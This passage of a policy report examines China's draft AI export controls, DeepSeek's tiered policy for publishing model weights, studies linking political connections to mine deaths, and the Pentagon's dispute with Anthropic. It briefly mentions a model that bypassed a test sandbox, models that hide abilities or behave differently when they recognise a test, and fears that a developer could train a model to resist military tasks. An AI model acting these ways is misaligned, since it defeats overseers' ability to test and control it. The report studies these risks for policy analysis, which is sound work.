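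The treatment of open weights is harder to defend on safety grounds. A developer that published a model's weights worldwide would get an automatic licence, while one that installed the same model for a single foreign hospital might need an ordinary licence. The spokesperson justified automatic licences as support for open-source innovation and said they would let companies export almost as soon as they had reported the transaction.

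In their draft, the ministries chose to exempt models that were already open and give future ones an easy route, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reported. This is the most striking change from the ideas that circulated beforehand. In May 2026, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed that developers complete a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under their proposal, the government would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. The Straits Times cited this proposal as a hint of what the government might do.

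Kimi K3, which bypassed a British test sandbox in August, would fall under the draft's controls because of its size. But its open-weight version is already public, so 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on it. The next open model of this kind would qualify for an automatic licence.

### Whether the list addresses severe harm

Several items on the draft list do concern severe harm. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use the malicious code technology against critical infrastructure, and said restrictions should keep AI under human control. The draft would also ban exports of certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, partly for biosecurity.

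Some of the criteria for AI agents are also relevant to loss of control. 荣 reports that an agent technology would need a licence if it could, for example, plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, with minimum accuracy rates for each. Such an agent could cause more trouble if it escaped. But the criteria measure performance, not whether the agent obeys a shutdown command or hides its abilities from testers. The licence requirement would become a ban if the agent were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

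For general-purpose models, the three tests and the data rules don't include a test for dangerous capabilities. A harmless model could be kept in China because it was trained on protected data, and a small model skilled at designing biological weapons could be exported if it met none of the tests. The state-affiliated 玉渊谭天 describes the priorities as data security, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say another aim is to keep core technology from leaving the country.

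Like filing, export rules don't cover internal use, since they apply only when technology crosses the border. They could help protect against the theft of model weights by making companies keep better track of who receives them, but registration doesn't require any particular security measures.

The commerce ministry could still use the licence for safety. It could make the automatic licence for open weights depend on an outside laboratory's tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The main obstacle is probably that the ministry would have to give up its promise of almost immediate export for open-weight models.

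### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set itself much more demanding conditions in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes deceiving large numbers of people and swaying individuals who make very important decisions.

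In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to find out what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier, as 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and other Chinese journalists describe:

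| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier reference models | No release unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin, plus committee approval |

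TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that each area has its own tier. A model could be L1 for biological risks and L3 for cyberattacks, and its excellent biological results wouldn't improve its cyberattack tier. This avoids the averaging problem in the national filing standard.

DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Suppose its next model is better at hacking than any open-weight model but worse than the best closed ones. DeepSeek might offer it online, with filters and monitoring, while it considers whether to publish the weights. To make that second decision, it would have to test the model without the filters, because they don't come with the weights. It would also prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages.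 ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) confirms that approval for one channel doesn't carry over to the other.

For L2 and L3 models, DeepSeek compares the remaining risk with red lines, or risks it would consider unacceptable. The red lines follow version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the framework defines a risk by where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and what the model would enable them to do. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

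A new ethics committee must approve publishing weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek decides when they are needed. The committee could be a real check if its safety members can stop a launch, but most members might come from teams that want the model released.

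### Where the policy could fail

The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. A sensible argument for this is that an attacker gains little from a new model if a better one is already free to download. But the comparison can also make everyone less careful over time, because each release could make the next one look acceptable. If a rival published the weights of a model that was very good at cyberattacks, DeepSeek's next model might fall from L2 to L1 without being any safer.

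DeepSeek seems to have thought of this, since its risk estimates are supposed to record both how much a model adds to existing dangers and how it contributes to their accumulation. Whether this would prevent an L1 release depends on how much weight the evaluators give to accumulation.

The safety margin for L3 is also vague. DeepSeek promises to document it internally, and 程 asks how the company will quantify it. Each model's documentation should summarise the test results and explain the release decision, so outsiders would see some of the reasoning, but they would still have to trust the company's judgement of how much margin is enough.

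DeepSeek's policy covers training more than the government's rules do. The company plans to assess models during training and before major updates, clean its training data and protect its weights against theft. But the policy's release tiers don't restrict internal use, even of an L3 model.

The greatest uncertainty is whether the policy still applies. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, and published screenshots of the page from before and after. Parts of its account rely on copies that other people had saved. 观察者网 gave no reason for the removal, and it seems that nobody had reported the document's return by 5 December. DeepSeek may have found a mistake, disliked the speculation that it would stop publishing weights, or changed its mind. It may still follow the policy in full internally, but customers and employees will find it harder to hold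 the company to a document that it no longer displays.

### Why DeepSeek may have adopted the policy

State pressure is a plausible cause of DeepSeek's release policy. Officials had talked with other developers about limiting open models, DeepSeek had reportedly registered its exports, and the national standards committee had warned about models that escape or deceive their testers. The legal experts' proposal in May also had three tiers. But no report shows that an official asked DeepSeek to write the policy, and the order of events can't establish that one did.

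The content of DeepSeek's release policy gives some reason to doubt that the commerce ministry directly ordered it. The ministry's draft would grant an automatic licence for open weights, while DeepSeek's policy could prevent their release. The policy also assigns tiers by a model's capability in four dangerous areas, while the ministry counts parameters and training operations. Another part of the government may still have put pressure on DeepSeek, since different agencies want different things from AI companies.

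Foreign rules may have had more influence on the wording. The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice names much the same four areas. A Chinese company with European customers has good reason to use familiar categories. But DeepSeek could also have taken them from Concordia AI's framework, so the resemblance doesn't show that it wrote the policy to satisfy European regulators.

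DeepSeek also has commercial reasons for having a safety policy. ChinaTechNews reported in October that the company had raised $15 billion from investors including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and large investors may want to see how a company manages serious risks. A safety policy could also justify keeping the most valuable models closed and charging for access to them. But many developers use DeepSeek because its weights are free to download, and news of the policy quickly made some of them worry that this would end. The company opened the document by reaffirming its commitment to open weights, presumably to reassure them.

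The strongest sign of genuine concern is that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models for systemic risks. Concordia AI published the assessment on 25 November. Other companies may also have influenced DeepSeek. 观察者网 reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced plans to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training for its next model to work on safeguards.

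All of these causes could have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The first serious test of DeepSeek's promises will come when it builds a model that reaches L3.

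## Workplace deaths and pollution: measured effects of state ties on safety

Researchers can't yet measure whether state ties make AI developers safer or more dangerous, because few developers publish their test results and catastrophic failures are too rare to compare across companies. But they can count deaths and violations at coal mines, chemical plants and power stations, which have had inspectors, political patrons and state owners for decades. Studies of these industries suggest that political ties often protect dangerous firms from inspectors, and that governments can weaken this protection by changing what they reward officials for.

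### Former officials and worker deaths

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in coal, oil, metals, chemicals and construction between 2008 and 2013. Their data cover 1,475 firm-years (one company in one year) and 1,332 worker deaths, drawn from company reports, government accident records and the press. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank.

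| Measure | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 employees a year, all firms | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Major safety violation reported, in years without deaths* | 0% | 4.6% |
| Major safety violation reported, in years with deaths* | 16% | 15.8% |
| Fined for pollution* | 7.1% | 17.0% |

*Only companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period.

Connected companies were also larger and had more state ownership. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate at connected companies was about three times as high. Among companies whose connections changed, the rate was a little more than twice as high, and the gap remained when Fisman and Wang compared each company with itself over time. State ownership did not consistently predict deaths, so the danger seems to come more from personal ties than from state shareholdings. If the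 same is true in AI, a list of state shareholdings could leave out the ties that most affect safety.

The table shows that newspapers reported no major safety violations at connected companies until someone died, and after a death the difference between connected and other companies disappeared. Connections may therefore keep inspectors away before a death without preventing punishment after one. This evidence is thin because the press reported so few violations. If connections made no difference, a gap this large in the years without deaths would appear about 11% of the time. The gap in pollution fines is statistically stronger, but it shrinks to about 7 percentage points after adjustment for industry, province and year.

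Connected companies were more profitable, which makes it less likely that their executives were simply bad managers. The government required construction companies to set aside 2% of project costs for safety, so a company could save a good deal by avoiding this spending. Within 30 trading days of a fatal accident, the share prices of connected companies fell by over 8% relative to those of other companies. Many of the executives left, but 19 of the 26 whose departures ended a company's connection found other senior corporate jobs, so executives may not have feared dismissal much.

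Companies might also hide deaths, but connected companies should find this easier, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Fisman and Wang found a similar gap for accidents with at least three deaths, which are harder to conceal. They still warn against firm causal claims because companies choose their executives. They also cite research suggesting that political ties can improve the treatment of workers at private Chinese firms. Both findings could be right, since a company can offer good, visible benefits while spending less on ventilation or training.

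### When the local government supervises its own mines

In March 1998, China's central government handed its 94 most important state coal mines to the provinces. The provinces then received the mines' taxes and supervised their safety. In February 2001, a new national agency took over safety supervision. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used these reforms to study what happens when officials supervise mines that bring them revenue. They compared 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005.

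The death rate averaged 2.5 deaths per million tons of coal, and it rose by about half that amount under provincial control. Jia and Nie suspected that officials were letting mines cut corners in return for bribes or shares. Such deals need trust, so they looked at whether the vice-governor in charge of safety was born in the province, which would make local friends likely. During the provincial period, provinces with a native vice-governor had about 4 more deaths per million tons, an increase of roughly 100%.

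The difference was absent before 1998, appeared in each of the three years of provincial control and then disappeared. This makes it unlikely that Beijing had sent native officials to the most dangerous provinces. Incompetence among native vice-governors could also explain the timing, since it would have mattered only while they were in charge. But deaths also rose more under officials who had been in office longer than average, which fits collusion better than incompetence because experience should have made them better at the job.

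The estimates are uncertain because they cover only 22 provinces, and the main results were only weakly significant under one of the stricter statistical checks. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), describes a correlation between decentralisation and deaths. A related Chinese study, *政企合谋与矿难* (聂辉华 and 蒋敏杰, 2011), found that collusion significantly raised death rates from 1998 to 2002. The effect was no longer significant from 2003 to 2005, after the safety agencies had been separated from local governments and coal production. The two studies share an author and much of their data, so the 2011 study is not an independent replication.

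The reforms suggest that governments can keep an interest in an industry without compromising safety if someone else inspects it. China's AI filing system doesn't clearly meet this condition, because provincial cyberspace offices may have to test chatbots from companies that local governments subsidise.

### Tying promotions to safety

Since 2004, China's central government has given each province an annual limit on accidental deaths, known as a death ceiling, which the province divides among its cities. Many provinces then adopted "No safety, no promotion" rules, which barred safety regulators and other local officials from promotion if they missed their targets. Eleven of the 31 provincial governments still had no such rule by mid-2014, so Fisman and Wang could compare companies in provinces with and without one.

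In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and by 30% at others. Deaths were falling nationwide anyway, but after adjustment for that trend and other differences, connected companies were hardly more dangerous than others once the rules applied.

Fisman and Wang explain this with a model of an inspector's choice. Inspecting a company has a cost, *a*, which is higher if the company has powerful friends. A fatal accident costs the inspector *D* in lost career prospects. An unsafe company has a chance *p* of a fatal accident in each of two periods, unless an accident in the first period forces it to become safe. The total chance of an accident is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*), and the inspector leaves the company alone if:

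*a* ≥ *p*(2 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose that *p* is 10% and *D* is 100. The inspector's expected loss from ignoring an unsafe company is 19. The inspector loses 5 by inspecting an ordinary company and 30 by inspecting a connected one, so only the ordinary company is worth inspecting. If a promotion rule doubles *D* to 200, the expected loss from ignoring an unsafe company rises to 38, and the connected company is worth inspecting too. A moderate change in officials' incentives can therefore greatly affect the companies they used to avoid.

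The rules may also have shifted the problem to pollution. Before they took effect, connected companies were about as likely as others to be fined for pollution, but afterward they were about 15 percentage points less likely. Fisman and Wang suspect that connected companies began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. The companies may also have started polluting less, which a count of fines can't rule out. Similarly, a strict target for one AI danger, such as cyberattacks, might lead companies to seek leniency on another that nobody measures.

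### Reports just below the limit

Officials can also meet a death target by changing the reported numbers. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), a later study of the death ceilings, Fisman and Wang found far fewer reported death totals just above the ceiling than just below it.

This is suspicious because luck alone moves the true number of deaths up or down by several a year. If 100 provincial reports all had a ceiling of 200 deaths, about as many should show 201 to 205 deaths as 196 to 200. If 30 reports fell just below the ceiling and only two just above it, some officials probably left out deaths or moved them to another category. Real effort could explain part of the cluster, since an official close to the limit in December might shut the most dangerous mines. But a single explosion can kill ten people, so it is hard to stop just short of the limit by effort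 alone.

Fisman told the American Economic Association that governments designing such incentives should expect inspectors both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) found a similar problem with China's One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better enforcement results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion.

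Some of the manipulation in coal mining involved hiding bodies. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) collected 180 cases from official, court and media sources in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*. After an explosion at the Lijiawa mine killed 34 miners and a rescuer in 2008, mine officials kept the disaster from the public for 85 days by moving bodies, destroying evidence and paying journalists 2.6 million yuan.

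People who conceal accidents now face prison, and companies face fines of up to 20 million yuan, but Yang and colleagues found that authorities rarely impose these penalties. Senior officials also have a reason to tolerate false reports, because they share the blame for larger accidents. County authorities must report an accident with ten deaths to the national safety agency, while one with nine goes only to the province.

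AI developers could face a similar temptation when they write their own test questions for China's filing procedure.

### Did the targets save lives?

Despite the cover-ups, Chinese coal mining almost certainly became much safer. Official deaths fell from 3.85 per million tons in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If the 2001 figure was complete and the true rate had not changed, mines would have had to hide about 98% of deaths in 2019. Even if they hid 80%, the true rate would have been 0.40, about 90% lower than in 2001.

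The targets don't explain all of the improvement, because the government also tightened licensing and closed many small mines, which had death rates almost ten times those of larger state-owned mines. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Chan and Gao that associates the death targets with better safety. The promotion rules provide more specific evidence because provinces adopted them at different times. That evidence also relies on reported deaths, so some of the 86% fall may come from better concealment. But concealment seems unlikely to explain most of it, because listed companies were under closer scrutiny than small private mines.

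The targets probably saved many lives but made the statistics less reliable. A government that wanted similar results in AI would need someone other than the developer or the responsible official to check the numbers.

### When governments regulate public bodies

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private facilities in the United States that provide similar services under the same environmental laws. According to a press release quoted by the Cato Institute, the study used records from 2000 to 2011 for power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. It included more than 3,000 power plants.

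The public facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them severely. These differences were smaller than those in the Chinese studies. A policy brief by Teodoro and Konisky (2015) charts the differences at public facilities on a scale that runs only to 30% in either direction, while Fisman and Wang found that political connections doubled or tripled the death rate.

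Konisky and Teodoro think that public bodies violate the rules more often because they find it harder to comply and face weaker consequences when they don't. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one may need politicians to approve higher charges. A fine on a public utility falls on the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the utility would leave them without water. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

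Some public facilities may break more rules because they serve places that private firms avoid. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of drinking water that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results contain several differences and broadly agree with theirs once they account for the methods. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions. China's large state-owned mines support his warning, since they were much safer than small local ones.

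Governments would be most likely to impose weak penalties on AI developers they own outright. They could also be lenient with a private company if they depended on its models for defence or public services, because officials would be reluctant to shut those models down. A small state shareholding would not necessarily weaken penalties.

### Why AI failures are harder to count

Fisman and Wang could detect a pattern because at least one worker died in 13.5% of the firm-years they studied. Frontier AI provides far fewer events to study. Suppose that each unconnected developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that political connections triple this to 0.3%. Researchers who followed five developers of each kind for five years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe at all, in which case they could not detect the tripled risk.

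Rare accidents also weaken the incentive that worked in the provinces. If *p* in Fisman and Wang's model falls from 10% to 0.1%, an inspector with 200 to lose can expect to lose only 0.4 by ignoring an unsafe company. Inspecting an ordinary company costs 5, so even that is no longer worthwhile. A harsher penalty would help only up to a point, because officials can't lose more than their careers, freedom and property. Officials who oversee AI would need rewards for finding problems before harm occurs.

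Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as AI models escaping from test environments or thefts of model weights, but these may be a poor guide to catastrophes. Even in Chinese workplaces, a 10% rise in a province's deaths went with only about a 2% rise in injury claims. Companies can also hide an escape more easily than a death, because an escape may not leave a body or a grieving family.

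Mine inspectors also know which warning signs to look for. Before a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan in 2010, gas levels had been above the legal standard for 22 hours, and the managers had ignored the warning. AI has no equally reliable measure of risk, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest and independent inspector could miss the danger.

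## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a label designed for hostile suppliers after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Governments can be lenient with companies whose products they need, but the department penalized Anthropic even though it was using Claude for military work in early 2026. Limits on how a customer uses a model differ from the tests and security measures in frontier safety rules, but the court ruling that upheld the label could affect both.

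### How a contract can add or remove limits

A government buyer can require something of a supplier, such as a security clearance, or forbid something, such as training models on government data. It can also override the supplier's own terms. AI developers usually have a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with their models. If a contract allows "any lawful use" of a model, only the law limits how the government uses it, and the supplier can no longer object to legal uses that its policy forbids.

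The military mostly got Claude through other companies, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The partners accepted a special usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

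Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see what the military asked Claude. If it learned of a violation, it could have complained that a partner had broken the contract, or perhaps declined to supply the next model.

The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

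### What each side wanted

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

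The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects (So, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). It also feared that a supplier could interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. In January an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

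The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials and their appointees, not a software company, should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from another company.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it may sound. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees to some uses that become lawful later.

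### From a contract deadline to a national ban

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

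The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll.

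The written justification came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received two designation letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

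### Two laws and two courts

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that each letter relied on a different law. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

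Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately. Challenges to a designation under the 2018 act must be filed directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February in a federal district court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

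| Measure | Whom it restricted | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies | Unlawful (district court, 27 August) |
| Hegseth's announcement | Every company doing business with the military | Unlawful (district court, 27 August) |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic, as a supplier or subcontractor for national security systems | Unlawful (district court, 27 August) |
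| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic, as a supplier to the Pentagon directly or through contractors | Lawful (appeals court, 25 September) |

In court, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's broadest threat. They said the section 3252 designation let defence contractors use Claude for their other work. Contractors could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid that in other ways.

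### The rulings from March to September

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended both announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 3 April the General Services Administration (GSA) restored Anthropic's products for civilian agencies.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It had not yet decided whether the designation was legal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings together kept Claude out of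 defence contracts, while other agencies could still buy it and contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work.

In her final decision on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. Michael had written that the supply-chain risk grew partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of such a risk in the record until after the disagreement became public. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

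Lin also thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The first point is the weakest, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts and may be right to worry about that dependence. It is harder to explain why officials would seek a new contract and a more powerful model from a company they expected to sabotage them.

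On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the section 4713 designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges thought any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

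Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the act covers deceptive and subversive conduct, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252, so both courts can be right about their statutes. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin thought it had punished the company for its public criticism.

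There is evidence for both. Hegseth's ultimatum was explicitly about the contract term, which supports the majority's view. But Anthropic's refusal of the term doesn't explain why civilian agencies with no role in defence had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". The two courts also reviewed different measures, and the evidence of retaliation is strongest for the sweeping announcements that only Lin ruled on.

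On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse notes that the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

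### Could Anthropic turn Claude against its user?

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in Lin's court contradicted this. Once a copy of Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The government's lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim.

They relied instead on a concern about future versions of Claude. The Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic trains each of them. At the May hearing, Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. If Anthropic trained the next Claude to resist certain military tasks, the Pentagon might not notice until it needed those tasks done.

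The Pentagon has some protection because it and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. These tests could miss a hidden tendency, especially in a model that recognises a test. But this problem affects every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Better tests for all suppliers would address the danger more directly than banning one of them, since the replacement could have the same flaw.

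Anthropic was different because it had openly refused to support two uses. The majority thought this refusal made it reasonable to fear that the company would build its restrictions into later models. Henderson saw it as the opposite of sabotage, because Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow.

### What the ruling could mean for safety training

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority broadly defined "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control a product, and "deny" as to decline to grant a function. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

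These definitions could arguably cover ordinary safety training. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with nerve agents is controlling the product so that it declines to do something. If a military laboratory wanted that help for antidote research, an official might call the refusal a supply-chain risk.

This goes well beyond what the court decided. The case was about contract restrictions, and the act requires officials to consider less intrusive measures first. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude, so that requirement may not restrain officials much.

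A milder conflict of this kind had already happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency suitable access, so that it could do its work without the public version losing its safeguards. The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

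### Limits on customers and safeguards against failure

Limits on use restrict what a customer can do with a model, even one that works perfectly, while safeguards against failure are meant to stop the model from doing something that neither the developer nor the customer wants. The commercial version of Claude has both. Anthropic trains it to follow human intentions, monitors it for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

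Claude Gov already had less outside supervision than the commercial version. Its monitoring system gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude behaved dangerously on a military network, Anthropic would probably find out only if the Pentagon or a contractor told it.

The ban on mass surveillance is mainly a limit on use, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which would be a failure of the model. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is closer to a safeguard against failure, since Amodei's main objection was that current models make too many mistakes. Anthropic could in principle drop this restriction once its models improved enough.

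The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for acting on its own conclusion, based partly on testing, that a model was not ready for a dangerous task. No law required Anthropic to withhold Claude from autonomous weapons, but frontier safety rules depend on developers being willing to make such decisions. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses would still have let the company test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights and comply with California's law.

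### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Citing the Wall Street Journal, So reported that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had both accepted the Pentagon's demands, and did not mention any restrictions that xAI had kept.

OpenAI kept some restrictions in its deal with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The deal's wording on weapons was narrower than that summary, barring the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

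OpenAI also described technical protections. Its models would run in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, it would control its own safety systems, and employees with security clearances would stay involved.

Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, but his criticism of the weapons clause had merit, because a promise not to do what law or policy already forbids adds little unless the contract would still apply today's rules if they later changed.

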